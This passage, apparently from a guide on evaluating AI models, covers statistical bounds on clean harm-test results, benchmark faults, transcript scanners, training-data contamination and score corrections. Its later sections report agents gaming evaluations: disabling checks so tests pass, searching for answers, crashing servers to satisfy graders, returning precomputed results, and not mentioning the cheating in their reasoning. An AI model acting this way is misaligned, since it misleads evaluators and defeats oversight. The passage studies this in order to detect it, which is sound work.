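The bound also applies to the average rate if someone sent the same 500 requests again. Some requests will be riskier than others, but for any given average rate, a clean result is most likely when all the risks are equal. Unequal risks therefore only make the bound more conservative.

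Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well near 0 and 1, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. The Bayesian method also gives a one-sided 95% bound of about 0.6% here. Inspect offers the Wilson interval and recommends it for scores of 0 and 1. Its Wilson interval would by default run from 0 to 0.76%. The upper limit is higher than 0.6% mainly because the interval is two-sided, leaving 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. The company could get this far more informative interval by changing one setting.

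All these bounds apply to replies that the scorer would mark as harmful. If the scorer marks only half of the replies that are actually harmful, the upper bound on the true harm rate doubles to about 1.2%.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should move someone who is deciding between two possibilities. Under one, the model has an unacceptable harm rate *p*ᵤ, and under the other it has a lower, acceptable rate *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is under each:

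likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither rate, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favours the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by the ratio gives the updated odds.

Kaur works through an example with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model with a failure rate of 0.001 has a 59.4% chance of a clean result, and one with a rate of 0.0005 has a 77.1% chance, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 44% after a clean result.

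At higher harm rates, the same test is much more informative. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio for 520 clean replies is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. This table shows how many clean replies it takes to reach a given ratio when the lower rate is half the higher one:

| Higher rate | Ratio after 520 | Needed for 0.5 | Needed for 0.1 | Needed for 0.01 |
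|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The ratio to aim for depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator thinks both rates are equally likely and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, the regulator should aim for a ratio of 0.01.

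Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result could change the odds within a given budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent trials, even a clean result can't halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur argues, evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. The 100,000-trial budget is an assumption. Sending that many requests to a model may be affordable, but writing that many independent requests is much harder.

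Kaur also says that a clean result can outweigh a single harmful reply. When comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because both results favour the lower rate. At a 1% rate, we would expect about five harmful replies in 520, so finding only one is also evidence for 0.5%. If the question is whether the model can produce some dangerous output at all, one reproducible example is enough to show that it can, while a clean result provides almost no evidence.

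#### More effective tests

The formula also applies to people who try to make a model misbehave. If a skilled team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign has a ratio of (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.11. Matching that ratio with a fixed list of prompts would take about 4,400 clean replies if unsafe models misbehave at a rate of 0.001 per prompt and acceptable ones at 0.0005.

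If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, each failure has a ratio of only 0.67. A high success rate alone therefore does not make an attack a good test. These rates are illustrative. To measure the rate for unsafe models, evaluators would need to try the procedure on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that developers almost never publish such a rate.

A campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

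#### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites. Suppose one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has 0.5%. The chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% with XSTest, which has 250 relevant prompts, to 59.3% with a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. It is 22.6% with AdvBench and 18.7% with HarmBench, both collections of harmful requests. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

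The suites did better at ruling out a high harm rate for a single model. Seven of the eight have enough prompts that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. None has enough prompts to meet that standard for a rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would have a 59.4% chance of a clean result on AdvBench and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

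The audit provides little information about the quality of the suites, because Kaur took only the number of prompts from each one and assumed the harm rates. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test for excessive refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. But the arithmetic would apply equally to a perfect set of 520 requests.

### Are the trials independent?

The 0.6% bound and the likelihood ratios depend on the assumption that each request is an independent draw. Harmful-request tests often contain many prompts written from a few templates, so a model that refuses one version of a template may well refuse the others.

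Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per group and *ρ* is the correlation between scores within a group. If the company's 500 requests are ten versions each of 50 ideas and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing 500 by 1.9 gives the equivalent of about 263 independent requests, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1.1%.

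Kaur notes that this is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own harm rate. Under that model, with the same correlation, the bound is about 0.9%. If the ten versions always produced the same result, there would be only 50 independent trials and the bound would be 5.8%.

The company can't estimate *ρ* from 500 zeros, because there are no failures to show whether failures tend to occur together. It could check whether harmful replies from an earlier checkpoint came from the same groups. The correlation may have changed during training, so it would be sensible to try a range of values.

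Sampling several replies to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts in the document it published with Claude 2. Kaur notes that Anthropic drew five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate that the share of prompts that draw a harmful reply is probably between 0.3% and 3.1%, but they can't calculate the share of replies that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

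The bound also assumes that the 500 requests are a random sample of the requests that matter. If they all ask directly, the bound does not apply to requests disguised as fiction. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is expected of misuse tests, since most people ask chatbots for ordinary things. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

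### The best of many runs

An error bar describes the uncertainty in a single run that the evaluator would have reported whatever the result. If a team runs a test ten times and publishes the best score, that score will tend to be too high. If the runs differ only by chance and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean. The best of two will average about 0.6 points above it, and the best of 27 about 2.0.

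For a harm test, the team would choose the checkpoint with the lowest harm rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 0.4%. Each has a 13% chance of giving no harmful replies to 500 requests. If the results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten will give none. The team could then release that checkpoint and truthfully report a score of 0.000, although it is no safer than the others.

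Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a leaderboard that rates models using visitors' votes. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

To see how much chance could affect the ratings, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

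Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing more versions, but they report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Testing more versions does give an advantage, because the highest of several noisy scores is on average higher than any one of them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

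Developers normally test several versions and keep the best, and the chosen version may really be better. But its winning score also reflects the luck that helped it win, so the score can't show how much of the lead is real. Retesting the chosen version with fresh votes or items would give an unbiased estimate of its performance.

### Keeping the final items separate

Teams can also select a result without running many models, by repeatedly adjusting a prompt and checking the score until it looks good. Some of the improvement will come from fitting the prompt to those particular items.

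The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* calls tuning on the items used for the final result one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The network brings together ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

- **Exploratory:** two to five items for trying things by hand and reading the replies.
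- **Tuning:** typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
- **Final:** typically 20–30%, which evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning.

It also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and rejected, which would show readers how much selection took place.

The guidance covers capability tests and leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, but the same risk exists in a harm test. A developer might rewrite the system instructions until the model refuses every request in the test. With 500 requests, the developer could use 5 for exploration, 370 for tuning and 125 for the final test. If the requests come in groups, each group should stay within one of these sets. Otherwise the developer might tune on one wording of a request and test on another.

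Dividing the requests leaves fewer for the final test, which makes its result less precise. If the model gives no harmful replies to 125 requests, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 2.4%, four times the bound for 500. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. The company could avoid much of the loss of precision by tuning on its existing requests and writing 500 new ones for the final test. If the model fails that test and the team changes the instructions in response, those 500 become tuning items, and the next test will need new requests.

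## What reading the transcripts adds to the score

A precise score still doesn't show why a model passed or failed. A coding agent that fixes a bug by working out what is wrong with the program scores 1, and so does one that copies the official fix from the project's history. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should study transcripts systematically because pass rates discard this information. In one of their examples, two coding agents both score 0, although one fails because of a small syntax error and the other because it deletes an entire branch of a project.

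Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, used transcripts to sort 56 failures on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results. In CORE-Agent, a scaffold built by the test's developers, 14 of the 26 failures came from computing the wrong quantity. In another scaffold, OpenCode, none of the 20 failures had that cause; 6 came from software packages that the agent couldn't get to work, and 8 from the agent running out of time while trying one failed fix after another. The two failure counts alone wouldn't show what to repair in either scaffold.

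Failed attempts to help also score 0 in the harm test. If 40 of the 500 replies were failed attempts to help, the model did not refuse those requests, and a more capable version might succeed.

### Building a refusal scanner

People can read 500 short replies, but not thousands of long agent transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a scanner for them. Its example uses Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges on which models had scored unexpectedly low.

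1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers wanted to know whether something other than a lack of skill had lowered the scores.
2. **Prepare the data.** They collected the logs, removed empty and incomplete runs, and checked that each model had the same number of attempts. Removing incomplete runs suited this question, but would be a mistake in a study of crashes.
3. **Read some transcripts.** In several low-scoring attempts, the agent called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed refusals in other words.
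4. **Refine the question.** The broad question of whether the test had worked became whether refusals had caused failures. The researchers also listed what to look for, including agents that drift into some other activity without openly refusing.
5. **Build the scanner.** A language model reads the whole transcript and chooses one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but then makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) or critical refusal (it never attempts the task). It needs the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of labelling the transcript, so the researchers clarified the prompt.
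6. **Validate it.** A researcher labelled a quarter of the data by hand. On whether a transcript contained a refusal, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1. The scanner chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time.
7. **Use the results.** The researchers counted refusals for each model. They could also rerun the refused attempts or test whether some challenges provoke more refusals than others.

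The validation result is less conclusive than it looks, because only one person supplied the labels and the guide is inconsistent about which model was the scanner. The researchers also changed the scanner after reviewing the validation results. They widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that give up and claim the challenge is unsolvable, so the published figures describe the earlier version.

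The wider definition could also change the conclusion. An agent may give up because it is unwilling to continue or because it is stuck. If the scanner counts both as refusals, evaluators may blame unwillingness for failures caused by a lack of skill.

### When most alarms are false

Recall is the share of relevant transcripts that a scanner flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose an invented scanner catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 5% of all other transcripts. Here are its results on two sets of 2,000 transcripts:

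| | Refusals are common | Refusals are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with a refusal | 400 | 20 |
| Refusals flagged | 360 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 82% | 15% |

For a behaviour that occurs in a share *b* of transcripts, a scanner with recall *r* that wrongly flags a share *f* of the others has

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates and most alarms are false. The scanner makes errors at the same rates in both columns, but the second set contains far more transcripts that it can wrongly flag. Using the share of flagged transcripts as the refusal rate would give 5.9% when the true rate was 1%.

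The scanner would still save a lot of work, because people could find 18 of the 20 refusals by reading 117 flagged transcripts instead of 2,000. Kirgis and colleagues recommend choosing the balance between false alarms and misses to suit the purpose. Someone searching for rare, serious incidents, such as a deleted database, should accept false alarms to avoid misses. Estimating how often a behaviour occurs, or what effect it has, requires measuring both kinds of error.

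In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for faults in agent tests and compared them with human labels. Their tool-failure scanner is a real case much like the right-hand column. Running on GPT-5.4, it had a recall of 0.74 and wrongly flagged 11% of the transcripts without a tool failure. Its precision was 0.16, which implies that only about 3% of the transcripts contained a tool failure. With so few real cases, the 95% interval for recall ran from 0.42 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same prompt, caught only 17% of the failures.

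Other scanners did better. The one that flags tasks an agent could pass by guessing had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.62 with GPT-5.4. These figures may be too high, because the people who labelled the final set could see the scanners' output.

Many false alarms occurred because the scanner didn't account for the test's purpose. In CORE-Bench, installing missing software is part of the task, but the GPT-5.4 scanner often reported it as a fault. On a version of τ-bench, the customer-service test, the scanner wrongly reported ordinary conversation with a simulated customer as an information leak.

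A clean scan also needs an upper bound, just as a score of zero does. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts evaluators must check to rule out a fault in 5% of them. If human readers notice 80% of faults, the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵ = 0.047

If the scanner catches only half of the faults, the number rises to about 120. Measuring the scanner's recall is harder because a reasonably precise estimate requires about 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten has the fault, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

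### Half the tasks in τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to examine the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings in a database and must follow a policy document. They studied 13 models on 50 tasks, using pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task.

The researchers first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which the more capable agents failed more often. They used these to develop instructions for two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looked for failures that were the test's fault. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50:

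- In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade.
- In eight, the instructions were ambiguous. One customer didn't want a certificate to be "wasted", but the task didn't define what that meant.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong. In one task, the answer key and the database gave different dates of birth.

Without these tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test understated the agents' capability by about half.

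The rise from 20.8% to 40.0% does not by itself show that the removed tasks were faulty. Those tasks made up half the test, so the original average lies midway between the averages of the two halves, and the removed half must have averaged 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks with that average would have produced the same rise, even if the tasks were sound but very difficult. The researchers also used low success as one of the signals when looking for faults, so the doubling partly follows from how they chose the tasks.

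The list of specific faults is better evidence because other people can check it. Kirgis and colleagues later learned that a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same test by hand. The Amazon team had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa 0.64), so many of the faults are probably real, although careful reviewers disagreed about several.

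The 40.0% describes only the 25 remaining tasks. If someone repaired the other 25, agents might find them easier or harder, so the average for the whole test could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The claim that the test hid half of the agents' capability holds only if they would do about as well on the repaired tasks as on the others.

The judges' instructions also told them to stop if the attempt had passed, so they could find tasks that rejected good answers but not tasks that accepted bad ones. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by CORE-Bench's developers, mentions that τ-bench has accepted bad answers too, counting empty responses as successes. Correcting both kinds of error would probably raise the score by less than correcting only the first kind.

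Without human checking, the judges would have removed too many tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.66 against the researchers' own labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, with a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.73. Flagging all 50 tasks would have given a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.50, so the judges mainly narrowed the search.

### Customers who ask for an exception

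In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to press the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues used a judge model to find attempts where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

An improper refund changes the database, so it would normally count as a failure in the ordinary score. The transcripts show whether the agent gave in to a customer or made a mistake, such as mixing up two flights. The difference matters to an airline because customers who learn that an agent gives in can keep asking.

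Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that some of these models would probably "degrade catastrophically" with adversarial users. Thirteen tasks with simulated customers are a small basis for that prediction, but the result is a good reason to test persuasion directly, with more tasks and some real people.

Transcripts can also show which kind of mistake is most common. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes using a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models studied. An overall success rate gives a wrong refund the same weight as any other failed task.

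### Faults in scoring and environments

CORE-Bench's developers had tried to make its grading tolerant. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the next result. For three runs with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula is

*x̄* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3)

Some programs gave exactly the same result every time, so *s* was 0 and the interval had no width. The grader then rejected correct answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. The harm test's standard error of 0 arose in the same way.

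After the researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out grading problems, the developers checked answers from Claude Opus 4.5 by hand. They marked its answers to eight tasks as correct and removed one task whose data was no longer online. Its score rose from 78% to 95%. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the 17-point difference to the strict intervals, but the developers say that some of the eight tasks instead had questions with more than one valid interpretation.

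The developers hadn't noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because few attempts got far enough for a correct answer to be rejected. Nadgir and colleagues later found that 15 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench's hardest version had errors, which can lower a score, and that agents could pass 20 by a shortcut, which can raise it. On a corrected version, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%, so the conclusion that leading agents had nearly mastered the test still held.

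Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from the non-profit evaluator METR, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. When METR (2026) later revised its task suite, it removed 15 of 170 tasks and updated 53, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on.

Sometimes a model fails because of a problem in the test environment. Kirgis and colleagues report that Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. UK AISI's *Analysis*, a page of Inspect's documentation, lists misconfigured environments among the problems to scan for.

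Refusals can also look like inability. Mohl and colleagues describe a review of 6,390 transcripts by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one model had refused about 30% of the tasks. It submitted its refusals through the answer tool, so they resembled wrong answers. If a model solves 40% of all tasks in a hacking test and refuses 30%, it has solved 57% of the tasks it attempted. The 40% accurately describes what the model did, but it understates the help users could get if they can get around the refusals.

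The largest of these audits concerns SWE-bench Pro, a programming test also used to compare scaffolds. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. A second review, with five software engineers per task, found 249 broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so neither total includes any faults in those tasks.

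Leading models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 27.4% were broken (the lower estimate), the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some tasks had tests that would accept an incomplete fix. Others had tests that required details missing from the instructions, which a model might guess or might have seen in training. Broken tasks can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but has withdrawn that recommendation.

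### Would better tests be enough?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not remove the need for transcript analysis, because designers can't foresee everything a capable agent will do. The faults in CORE-Bench support this argument, since its developers had validated every paper's results by hand. SWE-bench Pro also had faults, though it was meant to improve on an earlier test.

Reviewers can find many faults before running an agent. Mohl and colleagues cite an automated auditor that found 83.3% of the flaws in a scientific test without transcripts and 91.7% with them. On a second test, the auditor had only summaries of the transcripts, which helped inconsistently. Some faults, such as an error in scoring code that the agent can't see, never appear in a transcript. Evaluators should therefore check the code and the answer key first, then use transcripts to find what that review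 missed.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of a test is to predict what will happen elsewhere, where a shortcut may not exist. This is their reply to those who may say that only the outcome matters, and that finding an unexpected way to finish a task is also a kind of ability.

Some of the evidence for this reply doesn't depend on transcripts. METR's *Research Update* (2025) studied agents on 18 real programming tasks and found that working code often wasn't usable as it stood, because of its formatting, test coverage or general quality. That is a good argument against relying on automatic tests, but a reviewer could find these problems in the finished code. Policy violations are a better example of what transcripts can add. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved one. If an agent should have asked before buying something,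 the final order may look the same whether it asked or not.

### Who checks the scanner?

A scanner that uses a language model can make the same mistakes as other LLM judges. Kirgis and colleagues respond that finding one specified behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. This is plausible for explicit refusals, but the tool-failure results show that it isn't true of every behaviour. Two scanners with identical prompts agreed little about tool failures, with a weighted kappa of 0.18. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

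A model added as a checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. *Transect* (2026), which scans the logs of long agent runs, can use a second model call to verify a scanner's findings. By default, the verifier is the first judge model the user configured, so it may repeat that judge's errors.

Human labels give a better check, although people disagree too, as the two reviews of τ-bench did. For a rare behaviour, people can confirm every flagged case and quote the relevant passage. The transcript is then the evidence that an agent made an improper refund, and readers don't have to trust the scanner. The objection is much stronger against a claim that something never happened, because that claim depends entirely on the scanner's recall.

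### The cost

Mohl and colleagues note that some agent tests use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. Having a model read all the transcripts usually costs much less than running the test, even if the model reads them several times while evaluators refine its instructions. This is because most agent scaffolds resend the whole conversation at every step, so the test processes the same text many times.

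Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The model running the agent processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens

A scanner that reads the finished transcript once processes 200,000 tokens, about 1% as many as the agent. Caching makes the agent's repeated tokens cheaper, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens.

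The larger demand may be on people's time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that about 1,000 agent runs should take only a day, but a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before it changes any scores. Technical failures and repairs to tasks also cause delays, so METR's figures don't show how much of the time goes into reading.

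An evaluator with a fixed budget can first read a few dozen transcripts to find out, at little cost, whether the main problem is random variation or errors in the test. If it is random variation, the rest of the money is better spent on more attempts. On an airline task with a wrong answer key, more attempts would only give a more precise estimate of a meaningless number.

For the company with 500 harmful requests, cost is hardly an obstacle. One person could read all the replies in an hour or two.

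## When the model has seen, exploits or recognises the test

Someone who reads all 500 replies and finds only proper refusals still can't tell whether the model saw those requests during training, because the log covers only the test. The model may also have recognised the requests as a test without showing it in its replies. If it was run as an agent, it may have passed by cheating or changed the record of what it did.

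### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on web text that includes the questions and answers of many public tests. Researchers call this overlap contamination, and it means a model may remember an answer that it couldn't have worked out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores. Similarly, a model could learn to refuse 500 particular wordings in a harm test but still help if someone rephrased them.

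A remembered answer looks the same in the log as one the model worked out. A one-line solution to a hard problem does not prove that the model remembered the answer, because strong models solve some hard problems quickly. Evaluators therefore need evidence from outside the log.

To check whether a model has seen a test, its developer can search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders rarely have the data. Outsiders can give the model the first half of a test item and see whether it continues word for word. If it reproduces a long and distinctive passage, it has almost certainly seen the text, but a failure to do so proves little, because a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question.

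Another method is to compare the public items with new ones of the same difficulty. Suppose the model knows a share *m* of the public items by heart and answers the rest with its usual success rate *p*. Then

public score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*

If a model scores 80% on 500 public items and 70% on 500 new ones, the memorised share *m* is (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or one third. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from 4.7 to 15.3 points, so *m* could plausibly lie between about a sixth and a half. The gap could also appear without any memorisation if the new items are harder.

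Evaluators can avoid much of this investigation by keeping the test items private. On 27 July 2026 NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which tests models on data that their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute datasets and developers can volunteer their models. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and is due to expand in four phases. NIST warns that results on the few early datasets may not predict performance in all real uses.

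Blind data make it much harder to explain a high score by memorisation, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the items for mistakes. Outsiders found the errors in τ-bench's answer keys because they could read the tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, suggests a compromise in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, in which evaluators publish data on a representative subset and hold back the rest. Hidden items can also leak when they are used, because the developer receives every question that an evaluator sends to a model on the developer's own servers.

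The company with 500 harmful requests could write new ones after training ends. If the model refuses the new requests as reliably as the old ones, memorised wording probably doesn't explain its score.

### Rates of cheating

An agent with web access can look up an answer it never saw in training. The transcript is much more useful here because it normally contains the search. CAISI's *Background* recounts that Scale AI caught models searching for answers to the benchmarks they were taking. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

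Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what the test actually checks, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. They separate "solution contamination", where the agent gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. They searched CAISI's old transcripts with a language model and found these examples:

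| Test | What agents did | Type | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed a newer version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that tests would pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server instead of using the vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

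The shares are lower bounds and count only successful cheating. They are shares of all logs, not just of passes, which can make the problem look smaller than it is. For example, if agents passed 20% of the CVE-Bench tasks, successful cheating in 4.8% of logs would account for almost a quarter of the passes.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found much larger differences between tests. ("Reward hacking" is a common name for this kind of cheating, after the rewards models receive in training.) An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the model cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function. The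 RE-Bench tasks were also harder and sometimes used a different scaffold.

In one case, METR asked o3 to write a faster version of a program. The model submitted code that found the correct answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat hardly reduced how often it cheated. When METR said that the task would help scientists and had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although it may not have believed the story.

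METR looked for suspicious runs by checking for scores that were too high and by having another model read the transcripts. On a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model reader found four real cases and the score check found three, including two that the reader also found. If the methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 4 × 3/2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. The true number could well be higher, because a failed attempt to cheat doesn't raise the score, and if it is also subtle, both methods will tend to miss it.

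In 2026, a larger study, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, used a language model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests and found attempts by every model it examined. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. These percentages include failed attempts, so they can't be compared with CAISI's. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge those results contain no successful cheating.

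The institute saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. CAISI describes an experiment with a different result, in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic altered coding tests so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The two results may be compatible, because a more capable model is more likely to find a way to pass when no honest solution can. Another advantage of impossible tasks is that a pass is itself evidence of cheating.

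A transcript can show that an agent opened a page of answers, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent understood about the rules. When UK AISI asked models about their own attempts, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes they may have misunderstood what was allowed. They often hadn't mentioned the cheating in their written reasoning. CAISI argues that the agent's understanding doesn't affect whether a score is valid, because the score doesn't measure the intended skill if the agent got round the task.

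### Correcting the score

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, with 50 honest successes, 20 successes through cheating and 30 failures. An evaluator could publish any of three rates:

| Treatment of the 20 attempts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 70/100 | 70% |
| Leave out | 50/80 | 62.5% |
| Count as failures | 50/100 | 50% |

To estimate the agent's honest success rate, an evaluator has to decide how to treat runs in which it cheated. Counting them as failures assumes the agent could have solved none of those tasks properly, and counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes it would have solved those tasks at the same rate as the others. That is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, because the evaluator would then be removing hard tasks from the test.

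METR (2026) ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It calculated the result in three ways from the same data:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
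|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

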